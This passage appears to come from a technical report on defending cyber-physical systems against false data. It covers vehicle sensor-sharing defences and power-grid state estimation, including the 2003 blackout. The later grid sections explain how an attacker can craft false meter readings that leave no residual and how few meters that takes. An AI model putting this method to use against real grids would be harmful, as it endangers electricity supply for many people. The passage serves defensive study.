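The defence also depends on good timing. The researchers delayed half of the lidar frames by a tenth of a second. With false alarms kept below 5 percent, the check found 35 percent of the false objects when it ignored the delays and 60 percent when it first moved each object to its predicted current position. Position errors of up to 20 cm made little difference.

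To test the defence outside simulation, the team drove three cars with lidar and radios at Mcity, a mock town for vehicle testing at the University of Michigan. They recorded eight scenarios and replayed them with false data added. In one, the driving software Baidu Apollo stopped for a vehicle that wasn't there. In another, it failed to yield to a real one and reported a collision. The defence gave a warning at least 1.5 seconds before each collision or hard stop. The sensor data were real, but no moving car received the false data, and eight scenarios are too few to estimate a detection rate.

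### Keeping a score for each sender

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) estimates how far to trust each sender from its record over time, whereas the occupancy check treats each moment separately. The method, MATE (multi-agent trust estimator), runs on a central computer that collects object lists from cars and roadside sensors. A sender gains trust when its detections match the combined picture. MATE also uses each sender's lidar data to work out which areas it can see, so a sender loses trust for failing to report an object in plain view but not for missing one behind a building.

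The score works like the share of observations that confirm a sender's reports. Suppose a new sender starts with one confirmation and one contradiction, for a trust of 1/2. After ten more confirmations, its trust is 11/12, or 0.92. Three contradictions then lower it to 11/15, or 0.73. Hallyburton and Pajic give contradictions extra weight so that trust falls faster than it builds. If each contradiction counts three times, the score drops to 11/21, or 0.52. These figures are illustrative, and MATE also weights each observation by how certain it is. The computer multiplies the Kalman gain for each sender's reports by a factor based on this trust, so reports from a distrusted sender barely change the estimate.

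The researchers tested MATE in a driving simulator with four senders at a junction. When one reported objects that didn't exist, MATE removed 94 percent of the tracking error that the false reports had added. When two of the four did so, it reduced the error by 76 percent on average. In a third test, one sender left out two real objects. The combined picture stayed correct because the other senders reported them, and MATE still identified the faulty sender.

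Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that dishonest senders are harder to expose when several coordinate their reports. They did not test senders that lie about which areas they can see. Their main results are reductions in error, which don't show how often an honest sender loses trust, but a later experiment measured this.

### Small errors and wrongly blamed vehicles

Both defences look for large contradictions, such as a car reported on an empty stretch of road. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies reports that misplace a real car by half a metre or less. The false position overlaps the true one so much that the check detects no conflict. But if the error persists over many frames, the receiving car's tracker follows the false path, and its prediction software may indicate that a neighbouring car is moving into its lane.

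In a simulator where the receiving car could react, such errors caused needless braking in nine of 12 cases. In another ten cases, the false data made an approaching car seem to be moving away, and the risk of a collision rose in four of them. Existing defences, including the occupancy check and MATE, caught no more than about 13 percent of these small shifts.

The researchers' own defence checks only objects that could change what the car does next. It compares each object's fused position with the car's own detection and, if they differ, compares the senders' data only for that small area. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of honest cases, it caught 58 to 84 percent of the shifts in simulated data, but only about half in real recordings. A 5 percent false alarm rate is high for a car that repeats the check ten times a second, although the earlier steps would filter out many honest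 cases.

A more sensitive check can also penalise honest vehicles, because their reports sometimes conflict. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed simulated objects on the road that lidar detects from some directions and misses from others. Every vehicle reported what it had detected, but the defence lowered its trust in the vehicle in the minority, much as the Airbus computer rejected its one working vane over Spain. In the worst combination of object and software, MATE's trust in that vehicle fell below the limit in 88 percent of scenarios.

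Even with ordinary objects, MATE distrusted the honest vehicle in 13 to 20 percent of simulated scenarios and 28 percent of those based on real recordings. Liu and colleagues chose the thresholds for these tests, so more careful calibration might lower the figures. But another defence, which compares features, cut an honest vehicle's influence to less than a tenth in about a third of frames.

Liu and colleagues found that the defences most sensitive to an error in a single object were generally the easiest to turn against an honest vehicle. Defences that smoothed out such errors blamed fewer honest vehicles but had less evidence for catching a real fabrication. A partial remedy is for each vehicle to run the check on its own data first and mark doubtful areas, which the others leave out of their trust scores. This reduced wrongful blame caused by the odd objects by 35 to 100 percent. The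 team also scanned full-size objects with a real lidar on a closed road and confirmed that detection depended on the viewing direction. All the vehicles were parked, and the test did not include the trust scores.

Another weakness of the occupancy check is that it treats the receiving car's own sensors as correct. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and compares each set of detections with the set from a tenth of a second earlier. Traffic changes little in that time, so the two sets normally have a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under attack, the similarity rarely exceeded 0.3. When it drops, the software splits the senders into two groups and tests which group's data still match the earlier detections.

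The number of dishonest senders can also be estimated from the share of groups that match the previous frame. A random group has about a 1 in 2 chance of leaving out a single dishonest sender, and about a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of leaving out all k of them. So if a quarter of the groups match, about two senders are dishonest. The method restored detection precision to between 79 and 87 percent of its level before the attack. It assumes that the first frame is correct, and an error that grows slowly enough could go undetected, because each frame would still resemble the last.

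### Interval fusion

Unlike trust scores, which rely on estimated probabilities, interval fusion guarantees a range that contains the true value, provided that the number of wrong sources stays within a limit. Keith Marzullo published the method in 1990, and *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) extended it. Each of n sources gives a range that should contain the true value. If at most f ranges are wrong, at least n − f are right, and the true value lies in all of those. The system therefore finds every point covered by at least n − f ranges and keeps the shortest span that contains all those points.

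Suppose a pedestrian stands 50 m along a street and five sources each report a range for that distance. The table shows one case where one range is wrong and another where two are wrong.

| Source | One wrong range | Two wrong ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | 47–53 m | 47–53 m |
| Car B | 48–54 m | 48–54 m |
| Roadside unit | 46–51 m | 46–51 m |
| Drone | 49–55 m | 52–58 m (wrong) |
| Car C | 60–66 m (wrong) | 52–57 m (wrong) |
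| **Result with f = 1 (four must overlap)** | 49–51 m | 52–53 m |
| **Result with f = 2 (three must overlap)** | 48–53 m | 48–54 m |

In the middle column, four ranges overlap between 49 and 51 m, so with f = 1 the wrong range has no effect and the result is correct and only 2 m wide.

In the right-hand column, two ranges are wrong but the system still allows for only one. Only three ranges overlap at the true position, while four overlap between 52 and 53 m: the two wrong ranges and those of cars A and B. The result excludes the pedestrian, yet it looks more precise than the correct result in the middle column because it is narrower. The usual test flags a source as faulty if its range misses the result entirely. Here it would flag the roadside unit, which is right, and pass both wrong sources.

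Setting f to 2 restores the guarantee, but the result is 6 m wide. Raising f to 3 would require only two ranges to overlap, so two wrong ranges a kilometre away could stretch the result that far. The result stays no wider than one of the original ranges only if fewer than half of the sources are wrong. The system therefore needs at least three sources that can measure the same thing to tolerate one wrong source, and at least five to tolerate two.

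Park and colleagues add a rule for sensors that are wrong only briefly, such as a satellite receiver in a tunnel. The designer sets how many wrong readings each sensor may give within a certain number of measurements, and the system treats a sensor as compromised only if it exceeds that limit. Without this rule, the system could disregard a vehicle's data because of one second of bad readings.

### The object that only one vehicle can see

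Sharing is most valuable when only one vehicle can see a child behind a parked van. But n is then 1, and interval fusion can't tolerate any wrong source. The occupancy check has nothing to compare, because every other map marks the space behind the van as unknown. MATE doesn't penalise the other senders for missing the child, but they can't confirm the report, so the receiver can't tell an honest warning from an invented one.

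The sender's earlier record helps, but it comes from other objects. A dishonest sender can report accurately for an hour before lying once, while an honest sender that has just lost trust in a dispute over another object may have its warning discounted when it matters. Liu and colleagues found that excluding an honest vehicle throughout their simulated scenarios lowered average precision, a detection score out of 100, by 5 to 11 points. That score doesn't show whether the lost objects were distant parked cars or pedestrians about to cross.

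A car can still respond sensibly to a report it can't check. Suppose a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a van on one pass in 1,000, and the sender reports 90 percent of such pedestrians. If the sender also gives a false report once in 1,000 passes, a report is right about 47 percent of the time, far above the 1 percent threshold for braking in the earlier example. If false reports come once in ten passes, a report is right only 0.9 percent of the time, which is below the threshold. An attacker who sends enough false warnings can therefore make the real ones useless.

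If the warning was false, the car loses only a few seconds by slowing down gently until its own sensors can see behind the van. The car should be stricter with a message that the hidden space is empty, for the same reason that it should be strict with a remote worker's "No" about a school bus. An unconfirmed "clear" should never make the car drive faster than it would without the message.

### What is on the roads

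Most of the equipment now in use warns drivers. By late October 2025, Volkswagen had built more than two million cars for Europe with Car2X, its short-range radio system, according to the company's *A milestone for greater road safety*. In a critical situation, the car shows a message on the dashboard and the driver decides what to do. The Volkswagen Group's release of the same title adds that more than 1,000 German roadworks trailers carry the radios and that roadside units cover Austria's entire motorway network. In the United States, Atlanta became the first "Day One Deployment District" for C-V2X, a rival system based on mobile phone technology, according to 5GAA's *ITS European Congress 2026*. 5GAA is an industry association that promotes C-V2X.

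Sharing detections of other road users is at an earlier stage. 5GAA's *C-V2X continues to drive the automotive transformation* describes a demonstration in which two vehicles shared sensor data and triggered a warning about a pedestrian. 5GAA calls it the first such demonstration on the road.

China is building the largest network in these accounts. 范 (2026) reports in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* that it had more than 11,000 roadside units by early 2026. In the first half of the year, 344,000 new passenger cars, or 4 percent of the total, had factory-fitted C-V2X. A draft national standard would require it in new commercial vehicles, and an unnamed industry source said that work had begun on a wider mandate. The engineer Li Keqiang, who leads a Chinese research centre for connected cars, expects to finish linking the shared data to cars' driving systems in 2027. India plans to require C-V2X in all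 motor vehicles from October 2028.

When cars first start acting on shared data automatically, few connected vehicles will be around to check one another's reports. If ten vehicles can see a spot and each has a 4 percent chance of being connected, the chance that at least one can report on it is 34 percent, but the chance that at least two can is only 6 percent. About five out of six reports would then have no second vehicle to confirm them, even where the view is open. The simulations, with up to five connected cars in each scene, therefore test these defences under easier conditions than early traffic will provide.

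## Power grids: misread measurements and undetectable false data

The laws of electricity link each reading in a power grid to many others, so software in the control centre can expose a bad reading by checking it against them. A car that receives a warning about a pedestrian behind a van, by contrast, often has no second report to compare it with. The grid check works only if the software has an up-to-date model of the grid, and it can't detect false readings that fit the model.

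### How a control centre estimates the state of the grid

Devices at power plants and substations measure voltages and power flows, and report which switches are open or closed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that a control centre collects these data at intervals of a few seconds to several minutes. A program called the state estimator combines them with a model of which lines are in service.

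The main unknowns are the voltage at each substation and its phase angle, which is how far the alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference point. Power flows from a substation that is ahead to one that is behind. In the DC model, a simplified linear model, the flow is proportional to the difference between their angles.

Suppose three substations, A, B and C, form a triangle of identical lines. Let x₁ and x₂ be how far B and C lag behind A, scaled so that a difference of 1 drives a flow of 1 megawatt (MW). Each line has a meter with a small error e:

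- A to B: z₁ = x₁ + e₁
- A to C: z₂ = x₂ + e₂
- B to C: z₃ = x₂ − x₁ + e₃

Engineers write this as z = Hx + e, where H is a table of coefficients, here with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The software chooses the x that minimizes the sum of the squared residuals, a method called least squares. It gives more weight to more precise meters.

Three readings and two unknowns leave one check, which is that the A–B flow plus the B–C flow should equal the A–C flow. If the meters read 61 MW on A–B, 32 MW on B–C and 90 MW on A–C, the two sides differ by 3 MW. Least squares spreads this mismatch evenly and estimates flows of 60, 31 and 91 MW, which leaves residuals of 1, 1 and −1 MW. The software adds the squares of the residuals and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a limit. For meters with a typical error of 2 MW, a limit of about 15 gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time.

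| Situation | Readings (A–B, A–C, B–C) | Estimated flows | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meters and model correct | 61, 90, 32 | 60, 91, 31 | 3 |
| The A–C meter reads 30 MW too high | 61, 120, 32 | 70, 111, 41 | 243 |
| Line A–C is out of service, but the model includes it | 151, 0, 122 | 60, 91, 31 | 24,843 |

In the middle row, the software detects an error but can't locate it, because all three residuals are the same size. A real grid has many more meters for each unknown, so software can usually find a single bad reading and remove it.

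In the bottom row, the model is wrong even though the meters work correctly. All the power for C now travels through B, but the estimated flows are exactly the same as before the line failed. An engineer can tell from the huge residuals that something is wrong, but won't find a broken meter.

Operators need a good estimate to run contingency analysis, in which software simulates the loss of each important line or power plant. If losing one of them would overload another, the operators have to act before the loss happens.

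### How a relay decides in a fraction of a second

A short circuit can destroy equipment long before a control centre collects its next set of readings, so protective relays act without waiting for instructions from the centre. A relay at each end of a line measures the local voltage and current and can disconnect ("trip") the line in less than a tenth of a second.

The most common type divides the voltage by the current to get the apparent impedance. In a short circuit, voltage drops and current soars, so this ratio falls, and it falls further the closer the fault is. The relay uses the ratio as a measure of distance and responds in three zones:

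- **Zone 1** covers the nearest 80 percent of the line and trips it without delay.
- **Zone 2** covers the whole line and a little beyond, with a slight delay.
- **Zone 3** reaches well past the end of the line, as a backup in case the equipment there fails. It normally waits one or two seconds.

A distant short circuit lowers the ratio only moderately, so zone 3 has to respond to moderately low values. A very heavy load at low voltage can produce the same values.

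### The 2003 blackout: missing line data and silent alarms

On 14 August 2003, the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio. MISO, which coordinated grid reliability across much of the Midwest, was supposed to warn FirstEnergy of dangers.

At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator returned a result with unacceptably large residuals. A line in another utility's area was out of service, but nobody had yet linked its status to the software, so the model still included it. An analyst corrected the model and got a good estimate at 13:00. While looking for the problem, he had turned off the trigger that ran the software every five minutes, and he forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch.

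MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but by then the model was wrong again because the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio had touched a tree and tripped at 14:02. The line was in the area of another coordinator, PJM, and its status wasn't automatically linked to MISO's software either. Its owner hadn't promptly posted the outage in the database that grid companies shared, and no rule set a deadline for posting. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service, and the engineer spent some 20 minutes trying to make the model fit. A call to PJM then confirmed that the line was out. The estimator was fully back in automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

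Losing the Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. According to the task force, the line mattered only because its missing status helped disable the software that could have shown how weak that grid had become.

Separately, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an alarm and issued no more. The company had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system, so the operators took the silence to mean that all was well. The rest of the system kept collecting correct readings and sending them to neighbouring control centres. Some paper chart recorders kept scrolling with their pens stuck at the last valid value. At 15:08, computer staff restarted a failed server and confirmed that its programs were running, but didn't ask the operators whether the alarms worked.

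| Time | Event on FirstEnergy's grid |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | A 597 MW generating unit on Lake Erie shuts down |
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm |
| 15:05 | A 345-kilovolt line touches a tree and trips |
| 15:32 | A second 345-kilovolt line does the same |
| 15:39 | The first of sixteen smaller lines begins to fail |
| 15:41 | A third 345-kilovolt line trips after touching a tree |
| 15:42 | The operators begin to believe that their grid is in danger |
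| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line trips |

Neighbouring companies had been phoning about lost lines for more than an hour. FirstEnergy's operators compared these reports with their own outdated information and discounted them, much as Hakuto-R's software rejected readings from its working rangefinder. The operators could have checked by going through their displays one by one, but they didn't know they needed to.

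The companies also disagreed about how much power Sammis–Star could carry. FirstEnergy used an emergency limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while MISO, PJM and the neighbouring utility AEP used 1,076. A load at FirstEnergy's limit was therefore 22 percent over the limit the others used. Investigators could not determine when or why the figures had diverged.

### Sammis–Star: a heavy load that resembled a short circuit

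Each lost line pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Shortly before Sammis–Star tripped, it was carrying about 120 percent of its rated current, and the voltage at its Star end was down to 90.8 percent of normal. Apparent impedance is voltage divided by current, so it was about a quarter lower than at rated current and normal voltage (0.908 / 1.2 = 0.76). The line was also carrying almost ten times as much reactive power as earlier in the day. Reactive power moves back and forth to support the voltage, and it changes the timing between voltage and current, which these relays also take into account.

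The result fell inside zone 3, so the relay disconnected the line even though there was no short circuit. The task force wrote that the relay "operated as it was designed to do." In the terminology of the car safety standard ISO 21448, this was a performance insufficiency, not a fault.

Without Sammis–Star, northern Ohio had no high-capacity path left for power from the south-east of the state. The power took longer routes and overloaded those lines too. Zone 3 relays, and zone 2 relays that engineers had set to act like them, tripped another thirteen important lines in less than five minutes. The relays were on different lines, but heavy load was a shared cause of their errors because they all used a rule that could not distinguish overload from a distant fault. At one point, a surge of 3,700 MW flowed anticlockwise around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario to reach Detroit and Cleveland.

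The cascade was over by 16:13. It had shut down more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants and cut off 61,800 MW of demand in an area with about 50 million people. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. Most of New England kept its power because it separated from the failing grid with enough generation to meet its own demand.

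The task force concluded that the relays did not cause the blackout but greatly expanded and accelerated it. An overloaded line takes time to heat up and sag. One smaller line ran at 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree. If the larger lines had stayed connected for as long, operators might have had time to cut off some customers and keep power on for the rest. Cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped could have prevented the cascade, though the investigators thought it might already have been too late by 15:46.

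Removing zone 3 weakens the grid's protection when the equipment nearest a short circuit fails. Many regions had nevertheless stopped using zone 3 on lines of 230 kilovolts and above.

### The Blue Cut fire: solar plants that miscalculated frequency

Thirteen years later, a brief fault misled solar plants in California. Solar panels produce direct current, which inverters convert to alternating current in step with the grid. To stay in step, an inverter continuously tracks the voltage wave and calculates its frequency, which should be close to 60 cycles a second (60 Hz) in North America. A large drop in frequency means that demand far exceeds supply.

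On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire reached a group of transmission lines in the Cajon Pass, east of Los Angeles. At 11:45, it caused a short circuit between two wires of a 500-kilovolt line. Relays correctly disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. The fault did not cut any solar plant off from the grid, yet 1,178 MW of solar output disappeared. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), by the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, gives three approximate causes:

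| What the inverters did | Output lost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down, typically for five minutes | 700 MW | They calculated a frequency below 57 Hz |
| Paused, then took about two minutes to return to full output | 450 MW | Voltage fell below 90 percent of normal |
| Shut down after starting to pause | 100 MW | Protection against excess direct current; cause unexplained |

The frequency of the western grid never fell below 59.867 Hz. But a short circuit shifts the voltage wave suddenly, and the inverters mistook the shift for a change in frequency. At 60 Hz, a cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds. If a fault delays the wave by 20 degrees, or one-eighteenth of a cycle, that cycle appears to last 17.6 milliseconds. An inverter that measured only this cycle would calculate 56.8 Hz. Measured over a full second, the same shift would lower the result only to 59.94 Hz. (The 20 degrees are illustrative.)

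The inverters waited only 10 milliseconds, less than one cycle, before shutting down. Engineers later played recordings of the fault into inverters and found that one model calculated a frequency close to its 57 Hz limit.

The short delay came partly from a misread rule. In NERC's standard PRC-024-2, the table for the western grid listed "instantaneous trip" for 57 Hz and below. Manufacturers thought this meant a plant must disconnect at that point. NERC's investigators wanted the standard to make clear that a plant is allowed to disconnect to protect its equipment, but not required to.

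The manufacturer and the grid operator agreed on a delay before disconnecting of five seconds for low frequency and two seconds for high frequency, and cut the waiting time before a restart to 150 seconds. The delay keeps the inverter connected through a disturbance that lasts a few hundredths of a second, but also for up to five seconds in a real frequency collapse.

The pauses at low voltage were harder to fix. One manufacturer said about 40 percent of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement to keep supplying current. NERC simulated a fault with much more solar power on the grid and found that low voltage could affect inverters producing about 7,200 MW. It recommended that any inverter that pauses return to full output within five seconds.

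Once the grid operator and the local utility knew what to look for, they found eleven such losses between August 2016 and May 2017. NERC then sent plant owners an alert about inverter settings, according to ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*.

Large losses still occurred. NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report*, on a loss of solar power in Utah, calls the unexpected loss of several plants during routine faults a significant risk. WECC, which oversees reliability in the western grid, lists four more losses in 2024 in its *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, including 1,046 MW in March and 698 MW in May. These figures include wind plants and batteries, and do not show how much of the loss came from miscalculated frequency. In July 2025, the US energy regulator FERC issued Order No. 909, approving a separate standard for inverter-based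 plants, PRC-029-1, which requires them to keep operating through defined disturbances.

### False readings that leave no residual

In Ohio, MISO could at least tell from the large residuals that its model and readings disagreed. An attacker can choose false readings that produce no such warning.

In the triangle of substations, a false 30 MW on the A–C meter raised the sum of squared residuals from 3 to 243. If an intruder also adds 30 MW to the B–C reading, the meters report 61, 120 and 62 MW, and the software estimates flows of 60, 121 and 61. The residuals are then 1, −1 and 1, the same as before the attack.

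The false readings match a grid in which C lags 30 units further behind A. Such a grid could exist, so the readings are consistent with one another, like a complete set of forged satellite ranges. If line A–C has a limit of 100 MW, the operators will try to reduce the load on a line that is actually carrying about 90 MW. The intruder could also hide a real overload by subtracting 30 MW from the same two readings at a busier time.

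Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works for a linear model of any size. Let c be the error that the attacker wants to add to the estimate, and let the attacker add a = Hc to the readings. In the example, c is (0, 30) and Hc is (0, 30, 30). The proof takes three steps:

1. With honest readings, the least-squares estimate is x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz. Here W holds the weight of each meter, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error.
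2. Adding Hc to z adds (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc to the estimate. The first part is the inverse of HᵀWH, so the two cancel and leave c. The new estimate is x̂ + c.
3. The new residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂, the same as before.

Any test that uses only the residual therefore gives the same result with and without the attack, however large c is. Changing the alarm limit doesn't help, and neither do methods for finding several related bad readings, which also start from a large residual.

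The attacker can go slightly further by exploiting the alarm's tolerance for small errors. In the journal version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) add a second, imperfect part to the false data. This part leaves a residual small enough to pass as ordinary meter error.

### The knowledge and access an attacker needs

The proof assumes that the attacker knows H, which depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that H is difficult to obtain. The layout changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the power companies' control centres have the current version. If operators have switched a line since the attacker copied H, the false readings may no longer fit the grid and can leave a residual.

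The attacker also has to change the right readings, either at the meters, many of which are inside guarded substations, or in transit to the control centre. Dán and Sandberg wrote in 2010 that many of these measurements travelled over unencrypted channels.

An attacker may need to control only a few meters. On a standard test grid with 300 buses (connection points, usually in substations) and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that changing one chosen unknown by a chosen amount required only 10 meters in most cases. An attacker who will accept any error needs even fewer. On an ordinary PC, finding an attack that used no more than four meters took about a tenth of a second.

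An attacker who can't choose which meters to control has a harder task. With m meters and n unknowns, an undetectable attack always exists if the attacker controls more than m − n meters. In the triangle, m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough. On the 300-bus grid, an attacker needs more than 820 meters to be guaranteed an undetectable attack, though some much smaller groups also work.

A false estimate does harm only if it leads to a harmful decision, and Liu and colleagues point out that experienced operators might notice something odd. In the triangle, B's demand is the flow arriving from A minus the flow leaving for C, so the attack makes B's estimated demand fall from 29 MW to about zero, while C's rises from 122 MW to 182 MW. Comparing these estimates with the expected demand would expose the attack even though the residuals don't. An attacker could avoid a sudden jump by introducing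 the error slowly or choosing a smaller one. Operators can also overlook much stronger evidence, as FirstEnergy's did for over an hour.

### Protecting enough meters to restore detection

The residual test becomes effective again if the attacker can't tamper with certain meters. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) calls the necessary group a basic measurement set. It contains as many meters as there are unknowns, and those meters alone are enough to determine every unknown. If these meters are trustworthy, their estimate can be used to check the estimate from all the meters.

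In the triangle, suppose the A–B and A–C meters are secure. The attacker can't change either reading, so the first two entries of Hc, which are c₁ and c₂, must be zero. This makes c zero, so no hidden attack is possible. Changing the B–C reading alone leaves a residual. The same argument works for any grid, because c = 0 is the only solution that leaves every protected reading unchanged.

*Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) shows that for the linear model, the number of meters to protect is one fewer than the number of buses, however many meters the grid has. For the 300-bus test grid, that means 299 of 1,122 meters, or 27 percent. Protecting even that share of the meters on a real grid is a long and expensive project.

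Not every group of 299 would work, since some meters duplicate information from others. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* describes finding the best group as a hard computational problem on a large grid and offers a fast approximate method. The order also matters, because installation takes time. The 2018 framework shows how to first block the attacks that need the fewest meters, since these are the easiest to carry out.

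Both the meter and its messages need protection. The control centre also needs trustworthy data on which lines are in service, because the argument depends on H being correct. In 2003, missing line status made H wrong even though there was no attacker.

### How realistic the threat is

The original theorem covers only the linear model, but large grids often need the more accurate AC model, in which the readings are a nonlinear function h(x) of the unknowns. To stay hidden in the AC model, the attacker has to add h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the readings, where x̂ is the operators' current estimate. The attacker therefore needs to know x̂, which cancels out in the linear model to leave Hc. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) describes this as a real advantage for the defenders, because outsiders can hardly obtain that estimate.

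In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) argue that the advantage is smaller than it appears. They describe the residual as the distance between the actual readings and the nearest set of readings that is physically possible. False readings close to a possible set therefore pass the test, whatever method produced them. To show that an attacker could find such readings without the exact model, they trained a neural network on past measurements and built the general form of the AC equations into it. An attacker using this method would need stolen measurements instead of the grid's plans, and power companies increasingly send such data to outside analytics services.

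Xiao and Weng tested their method on standard grids with 14 to 200 buses, using simulated measurements based on real consumption patterns. Their results are good evidence that the weakness extends beyond the linear model, but weaker evidence about working grids, where attackers would have to cope with changing layouts, missing data and meters they could not access.

Islam, Serpedin and Takiddin (2026) address the last of these limits in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*. They warn that earlier studies can overstate what attackers know and how far they can reach. The attacker in their study has no inside information about the grid or its defences and can change only some of the readings. The false values must therefore agree with all the unaltered readings, which rules out many attacks that seem possible in theory.

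Past intrusions show that attackers can get into industrial control systems, but not that they can deceive a state estimator. Xiao and Weng cite the malicious programs Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while replaying normal readings to the staff, and Triton, which attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant. Neither targeted a power grid. The intruders who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 opened circuit breakers through the operators' own control software. Attackers with that much access don't need a false estimate to cause a blackout, though they could use one to delay the operators' response.
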